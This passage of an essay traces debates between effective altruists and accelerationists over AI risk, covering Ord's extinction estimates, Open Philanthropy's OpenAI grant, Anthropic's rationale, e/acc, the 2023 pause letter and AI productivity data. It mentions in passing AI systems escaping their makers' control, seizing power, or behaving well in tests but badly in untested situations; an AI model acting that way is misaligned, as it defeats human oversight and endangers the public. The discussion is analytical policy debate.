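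Neglect is a good sign only if others have bad reasons for staying away, and critics of AI safety doubt that they do. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so they pay for some safety work themselves. 80,000 Hours leaves such indirect effort out of its neglectedness score and lowers the solvability score to account for it. Narrowly defined problems also tend to score better than broad ones. "Commercial AI" is a very broad category, but an AI tool for a disease that afflicts only very poor people might score well because it has no paying customers.

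### Ord's one in ten

Donors need an estimate of the probability of disaster to score AI safety for scale. Ord gave a much-quoted one in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, putting the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten. He put the chances for nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each, a hundredth of his figure for AI. That same year, 80,000 Hours recommended seven problems to people choosing careers and listed AI first.

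Ord based the figure on expert opinion and his own judgement, not on a model or past cases. He began with what he took to be the overall view of experts, a roughly one in two chance that someone would build AI agents in the coming century that could outperform humans at almost every task. An overall risk of one in ten then implies about a one in five chance that such agents, once built, would bring catastrophe, which is a judgement about how hard they would be to control. Ord accepted that the arguments were far from watertight and said his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range from about 3% to 30%. He thought a risk of one in 100 would still be a key global priority.

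In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a sympathetic reader found a factor-of-three margin of uncertainty surprisingly narrow for a subject on which people might reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude. The reader also warned that others may anchor on Ord's numbers, and noted that he never says exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. The term might mean only a system that seizes power against its makers' wishes, or it might also include one that obeys a dictator or upsets the balance between nuclear powers while doing its job. These dangers call for different remedies, so a donor who accepts Ord's one-in-ten estimate still doesn't know what to fund.

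A more hostile essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, mainly argues that governments can't trust these estimates, though it concedes that a reliable estimate of 10% over a few decades would make the issue a top priority for society.

There is also a statistical reason to expect the top risk on any list to be overstated. Suppose ten threats each have a true risk of one in 10,000, and forecasters' estimates are often wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The threat they rank highest will almost certainly be overestimated, and it will look like a risk of one in 100. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, titotal (2026) simulated the process and found that the top threat was overestimated by a median factor of more than 50,000. titotal, who disclaims any expertise in the subject,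 says the true factor could be orders of magnitude larger or smaller. The result depends on how badly one assumes forecasters err. Still, dividing Ord's estimate by 50,000 gives one in 500,000. With the solvability assumed in the table, a million dollars for AI safety would then save between one and two living people, and the case for putting AI first would again depend on the vast future populations that Bostrom counted.

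More recent estimates are mostly within or above Ord's range, but they add little independent support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as giving a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, most of whom were probably already worried about it, gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

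AI researchers as a group are less alarmed and much more divided. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyses a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the survey's question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%, with nearly all of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers are not independent support for Ord's estimate because, as Kauk notes, the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, including the published estimates themselves.

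Ord's premise about capability has held up better than his critics might have expected. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked a panel about AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Combined with the one-in-five chance of catastrophe that Ord's estimate implied if such AI were built, that would raise his total risk to 16%, although his definition also covered physical tasks. The disagreement is now mainly about the one-in-five figure, and discussion doesn't seem to narrow it. When researchers brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed, the worried group put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither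 group changed its estimate much.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, made the movement's best-known grant, $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a non-profit founded in 2015. Its early grants for safety research had been small. In 2016 it gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, despite strong reservations about MIRI's research agenda. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support 2017* (2017) records a renewal of $3.75 million over three years.

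Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, work that markets were willing to fund. The grant makes sense on the movement's principles only because it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who was to oversee its work on safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy's staff reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. They wanted to be close to OpenAI when that happened, and were willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

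Open Philanthropy also disclosed a conflict of interest: Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was already engaged to Daniela Amodei.

Critics immediately noticed the size of the grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) wrote that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI's main gain was the endorsement rather than the money, because by funding OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was vouching for it as a safety project.

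### Anthropic and the argument for building

Dario and Daniela Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, which announced a $124 million first funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of work on existential risk, led the round. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, then one of effective altruism's richest donors, led the next round in 2022. The backers stood to profit from their investments and to influence a company they thought would be careful.

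Amodei gave his reasons for building AI at all in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He trained as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to speed up medical research. By 2016 he was working on AI's risks and asking himself whether he should be in the field. He decided that the risk of a model escaping control or helping someone build a biological weapon depends on how its makers train it, test it and look inside it, and on whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. He thought people were wrong to treat the chance of disaster as fixed. He also reasoned that several organisations could build powerful AI, so one person staying out would not stop it.

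A careful company could also change how the others behaved, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Published safety methods can spread in the same way.

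This works best for whoever is in front, and Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". So Anthropic lowers the total risk only if its influence on other companies outweighs the harm from giving everyone less time. Amodei believes its record shows this, but he doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and as the company's chief executive he has an interest in the conclusion. Outsiders can read the safety research Anthropic publishes, but they can't observe what its rivals would have done if Anthropic didn't exist.

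### Why hardly anyone wanted to slow AI down

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, complained that for years most people worried about extinction from AI did not want to discuss slowing it down, though that seems an obvious option to consider. By Grace's account, they generally agreed that one shouldn't actively speed AI up, but they dismissed attempts to slow it, and the subject was close to taboo. Grace was describing one part of a large community, without a poll. *An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI*, posted on the movement's own forum, similarly describes both communities as at best tepid about a slowdown and at worst opposed to it.

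Some people objected that a slowdown might not be feasible. Rival companies and governments would have to agree to it, including some that are hard to talk to, and if it failed, everyone might die a few years later anyway. People also worried that pressure from safety advocates would mostly affect the American companies that already listened to them, so careful companies would lose their lead to reckless ones.

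The more technical objection was that a pause would build up unused computing power, which researchers call an overhang. While developers pause, chips keep improving and engineers keep finding more efficient methods. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, the same budget buys eight times as much after a six-year pause. The next model could then be a leap beyond anything researchers had studied, whereas steady progress would have given them several smaller steps to learn from. But the size of the leap depends on how fast chips improve during the pause. Chipmakers invest heavily because AI companies buy so much, and a long pause would presumably reduce that demand.

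There were also social reasons, since safety researchers and the people building more powerful systems were often friends. An August 2022 episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast compared this to a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties. Grace adds that people also hoped good AI would arrive in time to save their own lives, though they were less likely to put this motive in writing. Bostrom had recognized in 2003 that this is a respectable reason for speed on a person-affecting view.

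Grace's main reply was that people applied a double standard, because they would try to design a godlike, perfectly good machine but call it unrealistic to persuade some companies to wait. Societies often hold back valuable technologies, among them nuclear energy, human cloning and much medical research. She cited American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed 500,000 people a year. The case shows that restraint is possible, but an accelerationist could also use it to show the harm restraint can do. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular slowdown was wise, and called her first guess a strong "probably".

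### The charge that they sped AI up

Some critics accuse effective altruists of speeding AI up, the opposite of the accelerationists' charge. Writing in Palladium in 2025, Ben Landau-Taylor argued that "AI Doomers" spent years telling clever and ambitious people that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful, and that some of those people then founded companies to build it. Money for these companies came from the same circles. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, was a donor to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Tallinn was another important early investor, and the $30 million for OpenAI followed.

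The DeepMind part of this charge is probably the most damaging, because a young company with few backers needs each of them, but it also has the least to do with effective altruism. DeepMind started in 2010, before the movement had put any real money into AI, and Landau-Taylor himself says its early funding came from the rationalists. The charge against effective altruists in particular therefore has to depend mainly on OpenAI and Anthropic.

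A defender of the grant replies in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* that OpenAI would have existed without it. The defender says that Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, invited Open Philanthropy to take part and would not have minded a refusal. The defender also says that Karnofsky used the seat to make the other leaders spend time on safety and governance, but admits that it is hard to show what would have been different without him. If this account is right, the money did little to speed up OpenAI. But it would also strengthen Hoffman's complaint, because a company that didn't need the cash was getting the endorsement of the largest funder in AI safety. Such an endorsement may help recruit researchers who would otherwise have had scruples about joining.

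The claim about inspiration is harder to test. Amodei's own account doesn't fit it well, since he says he came to AI for the sake of medicine and began to worry later. Some people in the movement nevertheless accept part of the blame. One LessWrong commenter took comfort in having kept quiet about AI in the past, and so at least not having helped bring about OpenAI. Karnofsky has said that, all else being equal, faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare.

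Nobody has credibly estimated by how many months or years these bets sped up AI development. Landau-Taylor also sees no good reason to think superintelligence is coming soon, so the acceleration he describes is a disaster only if the people he criticises are right about the danger.

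## 2022 to 2023: the accelerationist reply and the word "decel"

In May 2022, a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement against the people most worried about extinction from AI. Slowing AI down was still close to taboo among those people at the time. Forbes later identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. *Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that several people replied by asking what e/acc was, and that Verdon has since admitted the announcement was partly a joke.

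Verdon explained the name in an online discussion in early 2023, recorded in an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He said a few friends used to talk on Twitter in the small hours and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Effective altruism was popular, so they "decided to troll them a bit" by changing one word of its name. Verdon's co-founder, who posts as bayeslord, said keeping the ideas vague had helped them spread because it gave critics less to attack.

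A fear of control lay behind the joke. bayeslord had read a 2019 paper by Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers what would happen if a future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. Bostrom concluded that only extremely thorough surveillance and strong global government could then keep civilisation safe. bayeslord took this as a recommendation, and found it more alarming as Bankman-Fried, a rich donor to effective altruism, gained political influence. Bostrom's claim was conditional, and he did not say such an invention exists, but a reader who already distrusted governments had some reason to worry about who would decide that it did.

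### The will of the universe

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory based on thermodynamics. They hold that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Life evolved because it does this well, and intelligence helps it find more energy. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it directs resources to whichever companies and groups make good use of them. They argue that accelerationists should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow. They add that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and that intelligence will need non-biological bodies to reach the stars.

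Even if the physics were right, it would not follow that people should help the process along. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body could feed younger organisms. The Independent reports that others criticised Verdon for being comfortable with machines replacing humans. Few people who hope AI will cure their children would accept the answer the newspaper reports from a supporter, that this would be evolution rather than extinction.

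The notes also contain an argument about markets that does not depend on the physics. Verdon cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. He infers that many competing companies and models will improve faster than a few that regulators have made alike. He also doubts that any planner knows enough to steer something as complicated as an economy. Many economists would agree with him about planners, but competition improves things by discarding failures after they happen, and nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone. The argument works only if any AI catastrophe would be survivable, and the two sides disagree about that.

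The founders were less hostile to safety work than their slogans suggested. The New Atlantis reports that both have repeatedly said they support efforts to align AI with human welfare. bayeslord called this work valuable "reliability engineering". Both opposed letting fear determine what people build.

### The letter that asked for six months

The most prominent early call to slow AI down came in March 2023, ten months after Verdon's announcement and shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies would not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were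 to use the time to write shared safety rules.

The institute said explicitly that it did not want to pause AI development in general. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that companies could keep selling existing products and researchers could keep making current systems more accurate and reliable. It suggested using the amount of computation in a training run to decide which new models were too powerful.

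On 29 March, Fortune (2023) counted over 1,100 signers, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The Decoder also named two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building AI. Three DeepMind researchers signed too. Within days the institute reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, though it had to remove some names that pranksters had added. The total eventually reached 31,810.

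Effective altruists had a part in the letter, but it was not theirs. The institute's staff wrote it after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other AI organisations. Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the institute, and Open Philanthropy had given it money for safety research in 2015. Stein-Perlman (2023) posted the text on the movement's forum as *FLI open letter*, where it scored 220 votes. But the institute also warned about propaganda and lost jobs, which have never been among effective altruism's main causes, and many signers had no known connection to the movement. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. He wrote in Time that governments should shut down large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

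No major AI company announced a pause. In May, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, but it did not commit them to stopping anything. In July, less than four months after signing the letter that called for a pause, Musk announced his own AI company.

The institute admitted in its FAQs that agreeing on safety rules would take longer than six months. By 2025 it was calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it, in a statement that more than 134,000 people signed. An accelerationist who suspected in 2023 that a six-month pause would grow longer can cite this statement, but it concerns a much more powerful kind of system than the successor to GPT-4.

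### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen was a famous supporter who brought the accelerationists a large audience. He joined the discussion with Verdon and bayeslord in early 2023 and called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He thought the main problem since the 1970s was stagnation, and that when the economy hardly grows, one group can gain only at another's expense and politics turns nasty.

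Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023) argued that people own and control AI as they do any other technology. AIwire's *'AI Will Save the World' Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes his central reply to the fear of extinction, that it rests on a "category error". He argued that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution made them do so, while AI has no such history and is no more likely than a toaster to decide to kill people. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) highlights the risk Andreessen considered greatest, that China wins the race for AI and spreads its methods of controlling populations around the world.

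Andreessen also distrusted the motives of some people calling for regulation. He used an economists' phrase, "Baptists and bootleggers", which he applied to the American ban on alcohol. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the ban. In AI, he argued, sincere believers in the danger are helping executives whose companies would gain from rules that keep out competitors. This is a fair warning about how people may use safety rules, but a danger can be real even if someone profits from it.

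Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" followed on 16 October 2023. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) counts 5,221 words, most of them in praise of technology and free markets. Andreessen listed ideas rather than people as his enemies, including "existential risk", the precautionary principle and degrowth. He wrote that any deceleration of AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation "Is a Form of Murder"*, applies the phrase to regulation, but Andreessen was writing about deceleration, and a rule can make a product safer without delaying it.

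404 Media also observes that venture capitalists like Andreessen would gain a great deal if only investors and customers had a say in AI. That is a reason to check his argument carefully, as with Amodei's argument for building Anthropic, but it does not refute it. A Fortune columnist (2023) more usefully asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. The Future of Life Institute had not asked for that. An accelerationist could reply that the best medical tools may come from general-purpose models stronger than GPT-4, so pausing work on those models would eventually delay the tools too.

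### Who counted as a decel

"Decel" was in use before the pause letter. In early 2023, Verdon complained of a "decel psyop" by people who wanted to slow things down to stay in control. Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, said decels were typically rich people, cut off from the rest of society, who took for granted technology that poorer countries still lacked. He also complained that decels blocked the free flow of information, and was delighted that someone had just leaked the inner workings of Meta's model LLaMA. OpenAI, which was about to release GPT-4, did not meet that standard of openness because it kept its best models to itself.

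The word spread widely in the autumn of 2023. In October, the economics writer Noah Smith applied it to opponents of vaccines, solar power and nuclear power in Noahpinion's *Don't be a decel*. On AI, he was more concerned about people afraid for their jobs than about what he called "a few online 'rationalists'". In November, TechCrunch used the word for the signers of the pause letter, adding that they still wanted to build AI, but more carefully. City AM's *Inside the techno-optimist cult influencing OpenAI's Sam Altman* applied it to supporters of AI regulation, including President Biden. That month, according to Vice, Andreessen was sharing posts that described Sam Altman's brief removal from OpenAI as a victory for "decels".

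Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) defined a decel as someone who believes that AI and other new technologies are developing dangerously fast and that people should deliberately slow them down. It quoted the TechCrunch passage as its example. Truthdig's *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests the word is also a play on "incel", an insult for a man who cannot find a partner. Verdon's use of "doomercel" in the same discussion makes that plausible.

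Within about a year, people had applied "decel" to AI companies that kept their models closed, people who refuse vaccines, an American president and Elon Musk. In his original notes, Verdon argued against "proponents of deceleration" in general, but he was more careful about effective altruism, singling out the "anti-AGI factions of EA", meaning those opposed to artificial general intelligence, a machine as capable as a person at almost everything. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in November 2023, is hard to classify. That August he had called himself a doomer who was "basically e/acc on literally everything except" building a human-level AI (Dazed, 2023), and many effective altruists could have said much the same.

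### The accelerationist case without the physics

The best case for speed needs neither the thermodynamics nor the insults. It has five premises:

1. AI will speed up medicine, so any delay costs the lives of people whom faster progress would have saved.
2. Growth compounds, so slower progress now leaves later generations much poorer.
3. The evidence that AI could cause extinction is speculative, while disease and poverty are certain.
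4. Overcautious rules have already done great harm, above all to nuclear power.
5. Anyone able to slow AI everywhere would have great power over it, and might well abuse that power.

The conclusion is that AI should advance as fast as possible unless someone finds much better evidence of danger. This reasoning fits badly with Verdon's view of the universe, because if the reason to hurry AI is to save people alive now, then a future in which machines replace them is a disaster.

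The argument from growth is stronger against permanent restrictions than against a pause. Suppose an economy would grow by 3% a year, and strict rules reduce that to 2%. After 50 years it is 2.7 times its original size instead of 4.4 times, so people are 39% poorer than they would have been. A pause that eliminates half a year's growth and then ends leaves them about 1.5% poorer, and that gap does not grow. The accelerationist therefore needs to show that a pause would become permanent or would slow growth for a long time afterwards.

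Andreessen complained that people who believe AI could cause extinction offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong. The complaint is serious, since Ord's one-in-ten estimate and most of the others rest on judgement. His point about toasters is weaker, because Bostrom's machine that turns the solar system into a calculator destroys people by being very good at a badly chosen task, without any wish to survive or hatred of anyone. In the same essay, published by his firm a16z, Andreessen also looks forward to AI curing all diseases, which nobody has tested either. An accelerationist might say that technology has cut death rates many times and has never wiped out humanity, but the lack of a past extinction is less reassuring than it sounds, since nobody would be alive to record one.

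Nuclear power is the accelerationists' favourite precedent. Smith calls the movement against it perhaps the most successful decel movement of modern times, and the show notes for Moment of Zen, a podcast on which e/acc's founders appeared in March 2023, include the question of whether people will "botch AI like we botched nuclear". There is good evidence that rejecting nuclear power did harm. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany began closing its reactors and burned more coal and gas instead. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year. Nuclear power was held back by excessive caution, but also because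 reactors were expensive and demand for electricity grew more slowly than power companies had expected.

The history of nuclear power is a better guide to energy policy than to AI. The accident at Chernobyl was terrible, but the rest of the world survived and engineers could learn from it. When Germany closed its reactors, it had decades of records showing that they were safer than coal, but nobody has such records for a machine more capable than its makers. Governments also restrict uranium enrichment, and few accelerationists would want them to stop for the sake of cheaper electricity. The history does show that caution can kill many people and that the victims are easy to overlook, but it does not show whether a limit on AI would be more like closing reactors or restricting enrichment.

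Fear of concentrated power was probably closest to the founders' own motives. Andreessen compared the people who want to guide AI from San Francisco or Oxford to communist intellectuals who expected to be in charge after the revolution. bayeslord's more practical worry was that if a few companies hold very capable models while everyone else has weak ones, someone who steals or copies a strong model can do enormous damage to a society that has never had to defend itself against one. Spreading the models widely would let people adapt gradually.

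That works for dangers against which defences improve as fast as attacks, such as spam. It works less well for an engineered virus, where a single attacker needs to succeed only once. The Future of Life Institute also worried about concentrated power, and wrote that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to risk losing control of civilisation. But its remedy included government tracking of large pools of computing power. People would see that as solving the problem or making it worse depending on whether they trust governments or companies more.

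### How much risk a year is worth

The argument from medicine lends itself to a simple calculation. About 62 million people die each year, out of roughly eight billion. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by an amount Δ would save Δ × 8 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

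Δ = 62 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.8%.

If only people alive today count, delaying AI by a year is worth it when the delay reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The threshold rises with the length of the delay and falls if AI would prevent only some of the deaths that occur during it.

| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Six-month delay | One-year delay | Ten-year delay |
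|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.4 points | 0.8 points | 8 points |
| One in ten | 0.04 points | 0.08 points | 0.8 points |
| One in a hundred | 0.004 points | 0.008 points | 0.08 points |

Even if AI would end every death, someone who accepts Ord's 10% can justify a one-year delay if they believe it would remove at least about a thirteenth of the danger. That is a reasonable hope for a year of hard work on safety. On the same assumption, the sceptical forecasters who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% could not justify the delay even if it removed the whole risk. People who share the same values and calculate correctly may therefore still disagree about a pause.

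The calculation's largest omission is everyone not yet born. Counting the people in Bostrom's billion-year future would justify a year's delay for a reduction in risk of one in a billion, nearly eight million times smaller than 0.8 points. The calculation also counts lives rather than years of life, and most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the threshold would fall to about 0.2 points. If AI abolished ageing, the people it saved might live for centuries, but so might everyone whom extinction would kill, and a simple count of lives would be about right again.

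The calculation also simplifies the delay. Doctors could keep using existing AI during a pause at the frontier, and new drugs would still need trials, so a year's pause might delay most cures by much less than a year. The calculation leaves out higher incomes and less painful illness, which would raise the threshold. Economists and philosophers have since built fuller models that include some of these effects. But no such model can show that waiting makes AI safer. If waiting made it more dangerous, Δ would be negative, and the lives lost to the delay would bring no gain in safety.

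### Replies from inside and outside the movement

Grace published her case for considering a slowdown in December 2022, after e/acc had appeared and before the pause letter. In one passage she answers the charge of decelerationism directly, arguing that loving technology means wanting the good kinds and doing without the bad ones. In her view, if someone thinks a particular machine will probably destroy the world, leaving it out of their utopia doesn't make them a Luddite, any more than leaving out radioactive toothpaste would. This is persuasive for anyone who shares her estimate of the danger, but to Andreessen it would sound like the way opponents of nuclear power felt.

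Grace also questioned the common assumption that AI is an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, each side does better by arming, whatever the other side does. But if whoever builds the AI first dies along with everyone else, a country that understands this should not want to win. Countries would have to believe in the danger, though, and a government that shares Andreessen's opinion of the risk will still think the race is worth winning.

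Some of the most careful arguments against a pause appeared on effective altruism's own forum, which held a week of debate on the subject in September 2023. Nora Belrose, a researcher at the non-profit EleutherAI, argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on older models, and she thought the field had made little progress in the years when it had no capable systems to study. She also argued that a pause would create an overhang of unused computing power and push work on stronger models underground or to countries with looser rules.

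Belrose was also more hopeful about alignment than most people in the debate. She thought AI was much easier to shape than animals or people, because engineers can inspect and adjust every connection in a neural network and run the same test thousands of times. Her critics could answer that engineers can see billions of numbers without understanding them. A network that behaves well in every test may still behave badly in a situation that nobody thought to try.

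Her objections apply much more strongly to a long pause than to a short one. If the computing power a budget can buy grows eightfold in six years, a six-month wait would add only about 19%, which is hardly a dangerous jump. Researchers in 2023 also still had plenty to learn from GPT-4. But such a short pause may also do little good, and the Future of Life Institute had already conceded that its rules would take longer than six months.

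Other contributors disagreed about a pause. Matthew Barnett warned that it could last indefinitely, and that enforcing it might require an international authority with sweeping powers. Quintin Pope feared that restrictions would concentrate AI in even fewer hands. These objections are close to bayeslord's, but they were more politely worded and appeared on the movement's own site. Holly Elmore urged safety advocates to campaign openly for a pause, because the public was more receptive than they assumed. Calling effective altruists decelerationists as a group ignores the objections to a pause in this debate.

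### Between the camps

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology and wants much more technology, found both movements inadequate. In *Neither EA nor e/acc is what we need to build the future*, an essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, he complained that effective altruists spend too much time on what might go wrong. He liked the vibes of e/acc but thought it had little to offer beyond "memes and vibes". He argued that safety is part of progress, and that people have to create it through good engineering and good government. He later told readers that he had not meant the essay as a case against worrying about existential risk. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* is harsher on both movements, and treats them as philosophical decoration for what Silicon Valley already wanted to do.

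Crawford's position is attractive, but it leaves open what to do when safety and speed conflict. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offered a more specific answer in his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means building as fast as possible the technologies that help people protect themselves without giving anyone power over them. His examples included better air filtration and early detection against pandemics, and more secure software against hackers. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observes that the essay combines ideas people usually think are in tension, and cannot be summed up as "go faster" or "slow down".

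This is close to the differential technological development that Bostrom had recommended in 2002, with more emphasis on keeping power spread out. It answers bayeslord's worry about surveillance better than Bostrom's proposal did, because clean air protects everyone in a building without anyone having to watch them. Its weak point is superintelligence, since air filters and secure software would help against a person who misuses AI, but perhaps not against a machine smarter than the people who designed those defenses.

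Buterin put the chance of doom from AI at around 10%, and wrote that AI differs from other technologies and calls for unusual care. He also described a series of Twitter polls in which he asked people to choose between delaying very advanced AI by ten years and letting a single group monopolise it. Delay won every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents were his own followers, so the polls are weak evidence of public opinion, but they do suggest that many technology enthusiasts who dislike central control would accept slower AI to avoid such a monopoly. In January 2025 Buterin suggested that governments prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two, in case AI became dangerous enough to need it.

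## 2023 to 2026: what AI has added to productivity and profit

The more AI adds to output, the more output would be lost to a pause, and even more would be lost to a cut in computing power as deep as the one Buterin suggested. In 2023 there was little data on how much AI adds, so accelerationists and their critics argued mostly from hopes and fears. Economists have since run trials with workers, surveyed thousands of executives and gathered about four years of national statistics. They have found large gains on individual tasks but, so far, very little gain in national figures.

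### Workers, companies and countries

Trials give the clearest results because researchers can give the tool to some workers at random and compare them with the rest. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 a workplace-style business problem, some with an AI assistant and some without, and rewarded good answers. AI improved everyone's performance, and people with less education gained much more. Education still made a difference in a second exercise without AI, so the assistant had improved people's work without making them equally able to do it alone.

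Many such studies have tested programmers. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) combines 14, ten of them randomised, with more than 3,500 participants. In *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a Nobel laureate, cites a study in which a coding assistant made engineers 56% faster, though he thinks the overall evidence is mixed. Half of the 14 studies took place in laboratories, and five counted saved changes or lines of code, which are poor measures of software quality. All 14 date from 2025 or earlier. Todd says in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that by April 2026 AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. Current gains in programming are probably larger than these studies found.

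AI can improve a service without increasing output. In a field experiment with customer-service staff at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that generative AI had a stronger effect on how customers experienced the service than on whether staff resolved their problems. Most of this benefit to customers would not show up in national statistics.

Companies report much smaller gains than the trials would suggest. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. The same executives expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity,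 and the Workforce*, got more positive results from a smaller American survey of nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers. They found gains that varied by sector, and the executives expected these to grow in 2026.

Executives are guessing, and few companies can measure what an office worker produces. Individual success stories are even worse evidence. Goldman Sachs compiled company reports with an average gain of 32%, higher than the Norwegian fund's 20%. In *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?*, the Financial Times columnist Soumaya Keynes gives such anecdotes about as much weight as parents' boasts in a playground.

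Output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The timing does not fit AI well, because growth slowed as AI use spread. Official figures reported in the Polish daily Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) put growth at 3.2% in 2024, 2.3% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve economists, concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

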